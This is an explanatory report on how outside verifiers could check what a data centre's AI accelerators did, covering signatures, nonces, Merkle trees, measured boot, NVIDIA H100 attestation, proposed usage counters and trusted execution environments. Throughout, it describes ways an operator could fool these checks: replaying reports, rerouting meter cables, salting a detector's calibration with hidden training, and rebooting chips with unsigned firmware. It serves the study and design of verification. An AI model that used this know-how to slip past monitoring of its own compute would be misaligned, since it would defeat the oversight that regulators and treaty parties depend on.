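# Trusted hardware and secure sensors as evidence of what an AI computation did

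## What must be proved about an AI computation, and to whom?

Verification of AI computation means checking, from outside an organisation, what it has done with its AI chips. These chips, or accelerators, are mainly used for training, which adjusts a model's numerical weights until it performs well on a body of data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Rules may treat the two very differently. A treaty might cap the size of training runs, or a regulator might require tests for dangerous capabilities before a company deploys a model widely. An inspector walking through a data centre can learn little about which kind of work the chips have done, because the same racks can do both.

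*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover operates the hardware and makes claims about its use. The verifier is the outside party that checks those claims.

Suppose a prover runs 10,000 accelerators and declares that for the past 30 days all of them did only inference, for a short list of named models. The declaration covers 7.2 million accelerator-hours, so a gap of one per cent is 72,000 accelerator-hours. The verifier has no reason to rely on the operator's logs, since whoever administers the machines can write anything into them. It also cannot demand to see everything, because the weights are among the prover's most valuable property and the requests contain customers' data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager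 and colleagues) describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less secure. The verifier therefore needs an evidence source (a device whose output it can use to check the claim) whose records the prover cannot forge.

### Accurate, compliant, complete

The declaration can fail in several ways, and evidence that rules out one may not rule out another. It may be inaccurate, for example if the logs list a small approved model but a larger, unlisted one answered the requests. It may be accurate but describe a breach of the rule, for example if one of the listed models never received a required approval. Or everything in it may be true and lawful, but it may omit a training run that used 500 of the accelerators at night. Work that ran on the hardware but that the prover did not declare is called covert computation,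 and a declaration is complete only if there was none.

Baker and colleagues build their framework on the same three questions, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. They also divide completeness into two parts, because the prover might hide work on accelerators that the verifier knows about, or might own accelerators that the verifier does not know about. Instruments in a declared data centre cannot detect what happens in a secret one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose to address that problem mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain and monitoring them, with inspectors and cameras or with location checks built into the chips. The example of the 10,000 accelerators assumes that somebody has done this and that the count is right.

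Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme detects violations about as well as its weakest part does, because a prover who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery. If the verifier would spot a false job description 99 times in 100 but an undeclared job only 1 time in 10, the prover would run an undeclared job and be caught 1 time in 10. They acknowledge, as a complication, that a prover could spread small violations over several parts of the scheme until they add up to a large one.

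### Five properties of a record

One record in the case states that accelerator 4,217 held a certain model at 14:00 on 3 March. The record should come from the device it names (origin), and nobody should have altered it since (integrity). It should not be an old record that the prover has replayed (freshness). It should belong only to the execution in question (binding). Finally, what it states about the physical world should be true (truth).

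Cryptography provides integrity, and much of origin, through two tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the string for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the string for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A declaration can therefore identify a model by the hash of its weights file without disclosing the weights.

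A digital signature adds a pair of keys. The device uses a private key to compute a signature on the record's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. If a meter signs a reading of 412 kW and the operator changes it to 312 kW, the check fails, whereas the verifier would have no way to detect the change in an unsigned reading. The operator can still delete a signed reading, because the signature protects only that one record. If the meter included a running number in each signed reading, the verifier could see that one was missing.

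A signature alone doesn't prove origin, because it identifies a key and not a machine. An operator could generate a key pair on a laptop, invent a month of readings and sign them all, and every signature would be valid. The usual remedy is a certificate chain, a series of signed statements that each tie a key to its owner. The chip's manufacturer signs a certificate for the key inside accelerator 4,217, and that key certifies another, which signs the chip's reports. The verifier needs to know only the manufacturer's root key beforehand. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that without the chain, the recipient learns only that some key signed the hash. The chain is reliable only if the keys in it stay secret. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that reports its own location. Anyone who extracts its private key can make it appear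 to be somewhere else.

Freshness fails when the operator saves genuine, signed records from an honest week and resubmits them after a dishonest one. *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, points to nonces as a common defence. A nonce is a value used only once. The verifier sends a random number, say 58 301 774, and the device must include it in the text it signs, so the device cannot have signed the text before receiving the number. A prover that could choose or predict the nonce could prepare its answer in advance. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a later IETF draft, describes arrangements in which the party relying on the result either creates the nonce or checks it at the end. Even a fresh signature can cover old information, such as a record of which software the chip started three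 weeks ago.

Binding a report to a particular computation is harder than establishing the report's origin, integrity and freshness. An operator might keep one compliant machine, obtain a fresh report from it that lists only approved software, and attach that report to outputs from a different machine. The report would pass the other three checks, but the verifier would learn nothing about the outputs. To prevent this, the signed text has to contain hashes of the job's code, inputs and outputs, and the signing device must have some way of verifying that they belong together.

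Two further uses of hashes stop the prover from changing its account later. The simpler one is a commitment. Every midnight the prover hashes the day's job log together with a long random number and gives the hash to the verifier. If the verifier asks for Tuesday's log two weeks later, the prover must produce a log and a number that match Tuesday's hash. The random number stops the verifier from guessing the log's contents. Without it, if the log contained the single word "training" or "inference", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched.

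A Merkle tree lets a prover commit to a long list of records with a single hash. With four records, the prover hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair-hashes into a single root, which it gives to the verifier. To show later that record 3 was on the list, the prover discloses record 3, the hash of record 4 and the pair-hash of records 1 and 2. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the original. For a million inference requests, such a proof takes about 20 hashes, and the other 999,999 requests stay private. But the tree doesn't prevent the prover from committing to a false log or leaving training jobs off the list. To check the jobs that are listed, the verifier can pick some and have them run again (re-execution).

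Cryptography cannot establish that a sensor's reading is true. If an electrician runs a second cable around a power meter, the meter will put a valid signature on a reading that is too low, even though its key is intact. Genuine readings can also mislead a verifier who compares them with a corrupted baseline. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one NVIDIA H200 drew, using a probe that the operator was assumed unable to touch, and built a detector from recordings of permitted work. When those recordings contained only permitted work, the detector flagged every five-second window in which training ran alongside inference. Kimpson then added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, as an operator could do by running training during calibration. Detection fell to zero in one of the hidden-training runs,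 and the detector gave no warning on permitted work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume the verifier has a perfect, unforgeable meter. The prover still chooses the workload, number formats and clock speeds, all of which affect the energy a computation uses. Meter readings alone cannot even confirm that the declared work took place, so the paper also has to assume this. To establish that a device's readings are true, the verifier needs some control over where the device connects to the physical world, such as a sealed housing, an inspector who traces the cables, or a second sensor that works on a different principle. Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful that this is possible, because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

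### Whom the verifier suspects

How much of this a verifier needs depends on who might be cheating. A dishonest employee of a cloud company may have administrator rights on every server but be unable to physically open one without colleagues noticing. Those rights still give the employee a lot of access because, as Gloria Z explains, the hypervisor (the software that divides one server into several virtual machines) can read each machine's memory in a standard set-up. Here the company itself may be honest, and the verifier may be one of its customers.

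A company that cuts corners controls both the building and the software. It can reroute cables, keep machines off the inventory and tell its staff to say nothing, although any accomplice could become a whistleblower. The chip's manufacturer has no obvious reason to help it.

A verifier has less to rely on when the party being checked is a state. A state that owns the building can keep inspectors out of a room, intercept deliveries, and press a vendor within its reach to certify a key for a chip that does not exist. Scher and Thiergart recommend judging each mechanism against the most capable states. A certificate chain that works well against an employee is weaker against a state, because it depends on the word of a manufacturer that the verifier may have no reason to trust. What a record proves therefore depends on who has to be convinced.

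The prover may also distrust the verifier. Under some agreements, as Harack and colleagues point out, each state is both prover and verifier, and neither will want the other's monitoring equipment to expose its secrets. Technical standards use "verifier" more narrowly. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which covers attestation (signed statements by a device about its identity and software), the "Verifier" only appraises the evidence, and a separate "Relying Party" decides whether to trust the device. The outside party in the 10,000-accelerator case does both, unless it hires someone else to appraise the evidence.

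### Cheating that has to stay hidden

Perfect security against a state may be unattainable, in which case the verifier has to settle for deterrence. The standard model of deterrence comes from secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Cryptographers in that field had mainly considered two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages. A malicious adversary may do anything, and defending against it takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, who may also do anything but wants to avoid detection.

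The definition uses a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If an adversary follows a strategy that can succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. The bound includes *p* because an adversary who behaves honestly 99 times in 100 can be caught only once in 100, however good the protocol, so detection has to be measured per attempt at cheating rather than per inspection.

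Aumann and Lindell remark that a cheat may weigh the risk of discovery against the benefit. In its simplest form the weighing looks like this. Let *q* be the probability that the verifier detects an attempt, *L* the penalty that follows, and *G* the gain from cheating. If the cheat keeps the gain even after discovery, cheating loses on average when

*q* × *L* > *G*.

If discovery also removes the gain, the condition weakens to *q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. With a penalty ten times the gain, *q* must exceed 10 per cent if the cheat keeps the gain and about 9 per cent if discovery removes it. Aumann and Lindell compare the difference to whether a bank robber may keep the money. A covertly trained model is rather like money the robber keeps, because the weights survive discovery unless somebody finds and deletes every copy.

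A low *q* may be enough if the violation takes many steps. Suppose hidden training takes 20 days, with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery each day. The chance of at least one detection is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The independence assumption probably overstates this chance, because a trick that defeats the instruments one day is likely to defeat them the next.

The penalty is the more doubtful term, since a state may value a lead in AI more than it fears any harm from sanctions. A failed check may also result from cheating, a broken sensor or a flipped bit, so a prover who can plausibly blame the equipment may escape the penalty even after detection. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to unclear findings, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary pauses of the cluster. Evidence that persuades outsiders would help too.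 *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that the party who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that it can publish and that a malicious party cannot fake to frame an innocent one. According to the paper, public exposure raises the penalty so much that even a small deterrence factor will discourage cheating. Ordinary signatures already provide some of this evidence. NIST notes in its signature standard, FIPS 204, that the recipient of signed data can use the signature to show a third party who signed it.

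Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services), and the other three depend on devices. The table lists the main sources of evidence among those devices and how a verifier might plausibly arrange custody of them.

| Evidence source | Who controls it | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip that attests to its software | The vendor designs it and certifies its key; the prover houses it | Hashes of the firmware and software that the chip loaded |
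| Trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator) | The vendor designs it and certifies its key; the prover houses it | Hashes of what the isolated part loaded at launch |
| Signed meter | The maker installs the key in a sealed housing; the meter sits on the prover's supply | Electrical power or energy over time |
| Other physical sensors, such as a current probe | The verifier owns them; they sit in the prover's building | Current, heat, sound or electromagnetic emissions |
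| Network tap | Both parties vet it; it sits in the prover's building | Traffic on the links between chips or at the edge of a cluster |
| Trusted cluster for re-execution | Both parties check its physical security | Whether a declared job, run again, gives the declared result |

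## How does a chip prove which software it started?

Software on the chip produces the report of what the chip is running, so an operator who replaced that software could also replace the reporting code and make it send the hashes of the approved version. To prevent this, designers have the chip start from code that nobody can replace. The manufacturer writes a small program into read-only memory when it makes the chip, and the chip always runs this program first. The program checks the next one before starting it, the next one checks the one after that, and so on up to the full firmware. The read-only program and the circuits it depends on are the chip's root of trust, which every later check assumes to be correct.

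NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), works this way, but the company has published only outlines of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted messages between the chip and its driver (the program a server uses to control a GPU), read the open-source parts of the driver, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

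### From power-on to running firmware

An H100 contains several small control processors besides the circuits that do the arithmetic. Gu and colleagues rely on a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer for the order in which these processors start, and on the driver for most of the detail.

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's own read-only code checks the same firmware again.
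2. The driver places two further firmware images in the server's ordinary memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, together with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first image, verifies NVIDIA's signature on it and lets it run.
4. The first image loads the second, checks it and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the accelerator from then on.
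5. A security processor called SEC2 starts. NVIDIA's patents give it the job of producing the attestation report, whereas an NVIDIA talk gave that job to the FSP.

The operator may have altered the driver, which runs on the server, but a forged image would still fail the signature check in step 3. However, none of these steps checks the host software, which runs on the server's main processor (CPU) and includes the driver, the operating system and the AI programs.

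### Refusing code and recording it

The signature checks above are an example of secure boot, in which each stage refuses to start code that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot instead records a hash of the code, called a measurement, and then lets the code run. Suppose NVIDIA has signed two versions of a firmware image and the older one has a serious flaw. Secure boot accepts both because both signatures are valid, so the verifier needs a measurement to know which one the chip started. Measured boot on its own would start malicious firmware, though it would leave a record. The H100 uses both methods, refusing firmware that NVIDIA has not signed and reporting hashes of the firmware it accepts.

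A measurement is useful only if the measured code cannot change it afterwards. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's attestation architecture, gives the example of a device with read-only code, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. To stop the bootloader from rewriting its own measurement, the read-only code must sign that measurement or store it where the bootloader cannot change it.

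Many servers provide such a store in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software can extend but not overwrite. At power-on a register contains zeros. Each time the boot code measures a component, the TPM updates the register by the rule

new = H(old ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If the server starts firmware F, then operating system O, then driver D, the register takes three values in turn:

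R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F))
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(O))
R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(D))

For a toy hash, let H be the remainder after division by 97, written as two digits, and let the hashes of F, O and D be 12, 34 and 56. Joining 00 and 12 gives 0012, which leaves a remainder of 12. Joining 12 and 34 gives 1234, which leaves 70, and joining 70 and 56 gives 7056, which leaves 72. The table compares this approved sequence with two others.

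| Sequence of component hashes | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 12, 34, 56 | 12 | 70 | 72 |
| Operating system altered: 12, 35, 56 | 12 | 71 | 75 |
| Operating system and driver swapped: 12, 56, 34 | 12 | 92 | 19 |

An altered stage changes the final value even if everything after it is genuine, because each value feeds into the next. Swapping two stages also changes the final value, though it would not change a simple sum of the hashes. With the toy hash, an attacker could still cheat. After starting the altered operating system, which leaves 71 in the register, the attacker would need a driver whose hash is 53, since 7153 leaves a remainder of 72. The attacker could find one in about a hundred tries by padding the driver file in different ways. With SHA-256, the same search would take around 2²⁵⁶ tries, which is far beyond any computer.

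The verifier can't determine from the final value alone which components ran, so the server also sends a log of the component hashes. The verifier applies the rule to the log and compares the result with the register value the TPM signed. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would produce a different result. But a TPM does not inspect software itself. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to supply the values, so the verifier must trust that component as well.

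According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes expected register values for each software and firmware release of its systems, but only for registers whose values stay the same from one machine to the next. The GPU's own report contains 64 records, according to Gu and colleagues, each with a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. With separate records instead of one accumulated value, a verifier can more easily see which component differs from what it expected.

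### The key behind the signature

Each H100 has its own Device Identity Key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. Fuses are tiny links that a current can break permanently, so the key stays the same for the life of the chip. NVIDIA says that on its newer Blackwell chips, the fused key is never exposed to software, firmware or the server.

The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe how the chip derives this key from its fused secret and measurements of particular firmware. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. An altered version of that firmware would produce a different attestation key, so it could not sign reports with the approved version's key.

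The same idea underlies the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. In DICE, the read-only code takes the device secret and the hash of the next layer of firmware, and computes a new secret from the two:

next secret = F(current secret, H(next layer)),

where F is a one-way function. It passes on only the new secret and locks the old one away until the next reset. Each further layer can repeat the step, so the last secret depends on every layer beneath it. The register rule chains measurements in a similar way, but DICE builds them into the keys, and a small device can do this without a separate TPM. An IETF wiki page describes one NVIDIA network card, the ConnectX-7, as having a root of trust of this type.

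The chain from an H100's report to NVIDIA contains five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the three that belong to NVIDIA: a provisioner certificate, whose key signs the device identity certificate; a certificate for the chip model; and the root certificate. The operator controls the driver and could supply a complete chain of its own that ends in a false root, so the checking software discards the root it receives and uses a copy it already holds.

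The driver and the GPU exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from another industry body, DMTF. SPDM defines how one device requests another's certificates and signed measurements, so server makers do not need a new protocol for every component. On the H100, the driver and the GPU also use SPDM to establish a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the traffic between them.

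### Who vouches for what

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among several roles. The table shows the main ones for an H100 whose use a treaty inspectorate wants to check.

| Role | Task | Who fills it for an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The GPU, through the driver |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | NVIDIA, by certifying the device key |
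| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | NVIDIA, through an online file service |
| Verifier (in the IETF's narrower sense) | Appraises the evidence under a policy | NVIDIA's attestation service, or checking software that the inspectorate runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The inspectorate |

The endorser is necessary because nothing measures the read-only code that starts the chain of measurements. The verifier has only the manufacturer's assurance that this code works correctly. Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for components that need an endorsement because no evidence exists about them. For the H100, the manufacturer's assurance is hard to check from outside. Gu and colleagues could not establish how the GPU hands control to SEC2, because the handover happens inside the chip and the firmware is closed.

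NVIDIA fills up to three of the five roles, which is awkward for a state that has no reason to trust the company. The roles can be partly separated. Intel describes a system with two independent verifiers, in which Intel's service appraises the processor and NVIDIA's appraises the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a verifier to store the keys of particular devices, instead of accepting every device a manufacturer certifies. In the example of 10,000 accelerators, inspectors could record each chip's public key on delivery and reject reports from any other chip. A certificate for a nonexistent chip would then be useless, but the inspectors would still depend on NVIDIA's design.

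The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the prover sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. NVIDIA offers a cloud service that issues such results. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence first and forwards it to the verifier for appraisal. An inspectorate would probably prefer the background-check model, since it could keep the original evidence and have a second laboratory appraise it.

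### Checking a report from accelerator 4,217

The verifier generates a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to the server. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU in an SPDM request for measurements, and the GPU returns a signed report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results the checking software then produces, which are mostly true-or-false values.

The software first checks that all five certificates in the chain are present, that their signatures are valid, that they lead to NVIDIA's root, and that none has expired. It also compares a firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the one in the report. The two match only if the certificate's key belongs to the firmware that the report describes.

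Next, the verifier uses the public attestation key to check the signature on the report. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a failed check can result from tampering, corruption in transit or a software bug in the device, and the user should fetch the report again before drawing conclusions. The nonce in the report must then match the one the verifier sent, which rules out a replayed report.

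Checking the measurements takes more work, because the verifier needs expected values to compare them with. The report gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU card. For each, the verification software downloads a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file of expected measurements. NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, and distributes them from its own servers. The measurements cover the fixed hardware configuration, firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up, settings that can change while the GPU runs, low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed proprietary data. The software verifies the signature on each manifest and then compares the hashes one by one.

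A mismatch can occur without any cheating, for example if the GPU was started in a mode meant for developers or has an unsupported firmware version. NVIDIA also issued an advisory about a repair procedure for certain GPUs of the H100's generation. The procedure burns fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel, and the GPU keeps working. This changes measurements that attestation covers, so a properly repaired GPU could fail the check with some driver versions.

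Among 10,000 accelerators, a verifier should expect a few innocent failures, and a dishonest operator could try to disguise cheating as one of them. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), one faulty attestation signal can lead an operator to wrongly reject hardware worth millions, so the group wants nearly all failures to reflect real problems before anyone scraps machines because of them. A treaty would need a similar standard. Otherwise, each failed check would start an argument about the equipment.

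Version checks catch firmware that is genuine but out of date. An old release with a known flaw still has NVIDIA's signature and a valid manifest, so it can pass every check described so far. The verifier should therefore set a minimum version. It also helps if the operator cannot reinstall old releases. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This does not establish that the hardware refuses the older version, which a verifier would want to know. The results also include whether secure boot is on and whether anyone has enabled the GPU's debugging functions.

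The last check is whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, meaning withdrawn it before it expires. The software sends the certificate's identifier to an online status service. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* explains that the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and that the request may include a nonce so that nobody can replay an old "good". In practice, NVIDIA's software makes this check while it verifies each certificate chain. Since July 2023, NVIDIA has answered queries about the certificates of individual H100s and those that support the manifests. If NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate, the user should replace the device. If it has revoked a manifest's certificate, the GPU may be sound, but the user must switch to another driver or VBIOS version.

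The outside party therefore continues to depend on the vendor. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its manifest, revocation and attestation services would require an account and an access key. NVIDIA also collects the internet address and unique device identity of GPUs that use the attestation service, so it could learn which chips an inspectorate was checking. The inspectorate can do the appraisal itself by running the checking software locally, but it still has to get the manifests and revocation answers from NVIDIA.

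### What a passed check leaves open

If accelerator 4,217 passes every check, the verifier has good evidence that it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU and that it started firmware NVIDIA released. The "driver measurements" provide less evidence about the host software than their name might suggest. In the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the measurements still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of the NVIDIA driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

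Evidence about the driver and the operating system has to come from the CPU. On Blackwell systems, NVIDIA checks the GPU's report together with measurements from a trusted execution environment on the CPU, which can cover the virtual machine where the driver runs. Without such evidence, an operator could use altered host software to control an approved GPU. The GPU does not measure the AI job either, so its report would look the same whether the chip then trained a model or answered customers' requests.

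Attestation is also limited by when the software is measured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, and NVIDIA says the exchange typically happens once, at start-up. The verifier can repeat the request with a new nonce, which may reveal settings that have changed since then. But the firmware hashes do not change if an attacker exploits a flaw in approved firmware while it is running.

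The verifier also has to know what the approved software does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. If a state compels a cloud company to install a compromised version, the hash correctly identifies that version, but nobody outside can tell that it is compromised. The group suggests either a single vetted audit that all customers can rely on, or public release of the software with a log that prevents the operator from quietly removing a version later. NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant GPU firmware closed, so a match with its manifest shows who released the firmware, but the verifier has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

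### Firmware that would keep a longer record

An ordinary attestation report covers only the current start-up. Suppose the operator finds a way around secure boot, restarts accelerator 4,217 at 20:00 with unsigned firmware, and trains a model until 06:00. The operator then restarts the chip with approved firmware, and an inspection at 08:00 finds nothing wrong. For a later report to reveal the overnight training, the chip would need to keep a record that survives a restart.

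*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses monotonic counters, which can go up but never down and keep their value when the power is off. The paper mainly considers using them to count arithmetic operations and licences, but they could also count starts with unsigned firmware. The read-only code would check the signature on the next stage and, if the check failed, add one to the counter before running that stage. The GPU would include the count in its signed report. A verifier who saw 0 at installation and 0 a year later would know that the chip had recorded no unsigned start in between.

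Such a counter could be simple. O'Gara and colleagues mention one option, burning a fuse for each increase, which is practical only for rare events, as unsigned starts should be. Unsigned firmware could not repair a burnt fuse. The chip would have to record the start before running the code, because otherwise an operator might cut the power after the code had run but before the chip recorded it. The verifier still could not learn from a count of 1 what the firmware did or how long it ran. If the operator found a flaw that bypassed the read-only check, the count would stay at 0.

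Trusted firmware could also report how much work a chip has done. Suppose the declared jobs on an accelerator account for 9 × 10²⁰ operations in a month, but its signed counter has risen by 10²¹, leaving 10²⁰ operations unexplained. If all 10,000 accelerators showed the same gap, the unexplained work would total 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the training threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The counter would record the number of operations but not their purpose, so the verifier would still need a way to check that the declared jobs were real and as large as the prover claimed.

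According to RAND work cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. They propose a secure meter that would keep its values outside the user's control. Fast-changing counts are hard to save because flash memory is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. The chip could save the count once an hour and use a small reserve of electrical charge to save it again when the power fails. Without that reserve, an operator could erase most of an hour's work from the count each time by cutting the power just before the hourly save.

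Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but least secure against a determined cheat, because firmware can reach them and they weren't designed to resist tampering. The second would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop working once it had used up a licensed allowance. At under 40,000 transistors each, they would add less than 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, an increase of less than 0.5 per cent. The third would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a separate processor that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure and its effect on speed is unknown.

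NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already offer secure boot, firmware measurements and signed reports. The lasting count of unsigned starts and the tamper-resistant count of work are still proposals. Ansari considers on-chip metering plausible but notes that it has no working prototype, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Even the existing functions may need to be rebuilt before rival states could rely on them. Baker and colleagues call for openly published, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, and for a way to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. They also say that insecure AI chips already in use may have to be replaced.

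## What does a trusted execution environment protect?

The driver, the operating system and the AI program run on a server's CPU, where an administrator can normally read and change them at any time. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of the processor whose contents neither the administrator nor anything else on the server can read or change. The processor also measures the software loaded into the TEE and signs a report.

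Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the system behind the app's AI features, uses the definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium. Under this definition, outsiders cannot view or alter the data in a TEE while the processor is using it, and they cannot alter the code. Customers mostly want the privacy, but a verifier has more use for the protection against alteration, which stops a prover from starting approved software, collecting a valid report and then editing the program in memory. Secrecy also matters to the verifier because the approved software holds private keys. If the operator could read the memory, it could copy a key and pass off another machine as the approved one.

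### Keeping the operator out of memory

Meta uses AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine. This kind of TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor still assigns each virtual machine its part of the server's memory, but the CPU encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. A small security processor generates a different key for each virtual machine and never shares it with the hypervisor, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext.

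A hypervisor that cannot read the memory might still tamper with it. It could move an encrypted block to an address where different data belongs. AMD makes the encryption depend on the address, so a moved block decrypts to nonsense. The hypervisor could also save an encrypted page and put it back later in the same place. For example, if a page holds a running count of training steps, the hypervisor could save it when the count is 1,000 and restore it when the count is 50,000. The old count would decrypt correctly because neither the address nor the key has changed. SEV-SNP prevents this by having the CPU check a table of which virtual machine owns each page before it allows a write. According to Meta, the main attack left to a malicious hypervisor is to deny service. A prover could then withhold evidence but not falsify it, as long as the hardware works as designed.

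Encryption does not hide which addresses a program uses. Some attacks that exploit these access patterns, for example through shared caches, are outside the protection AMD claims for SEV-SNP.

### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's SGX, an older design, protects an enclave, which is a region inside a single program, and leaves the operating system outside. According to Gloria Z, early TEEs such as SGX had little protected memory and needed software written specially for them. SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX can run an existing program and its operating system with few changes.

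This convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, meaning the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. An SGX enclave's memory should stay safe even if the operating system around it has a flaw, but a flaw in the kernel of a confidential virtual machine can expose everything. Gloria Z says the ideal would be no kernel at all, but the GPU driver needs one, so designers cut the kernel down instead. Meta loads only the GPU drivers as extra kernel modules, removes the network interfaces and disables remote login, so data can enter and leave only through a few controlled channels.

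### Bringing the GPU inside

A confidential virtual machine alone protects little of an AI job, because most of the arithmetic happens on the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU. In Meta's H100 servers, the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report at start-up, compares it with NVIDIA's expected values, and shuts down if they don't match. Otherwise, the driver and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other, so the host handles only ciphertext on that link too.

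In confidential mode the GPU also blocks the host's access to its debugging port and performance counters. This makes it harder for a verifier to estimate the GPU's work from those counters, because the verifier would have to get the values through the protected software.

Meta acknowledges that data in the H100's own memory remains unencrypted. It relies partly on the memory being in the same package as the chip, where it is hard to tap. Traffic between H100s over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, is also unencrypted. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic, for up to eight GPUs according to a 2026 NVIDIA account.

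A verifier still needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service evaluates the two together, whereas Meta's system makes the checks in sequence. The phone checks the virtual machine it connects to, that machine checks a second virtual machine that runs the model, and the second machine's start-up code checks the GPU. The phone therefore relies on measured software to check the GPU.

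Eight GPUs can run many large models, but they are far too few to train a frontier model. The 10,000 accelerators in the running example would form 1,250 groups of eight, and NVLink encryption would not cover the network between groups. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says applications must set up their own secure channels for that traffic.

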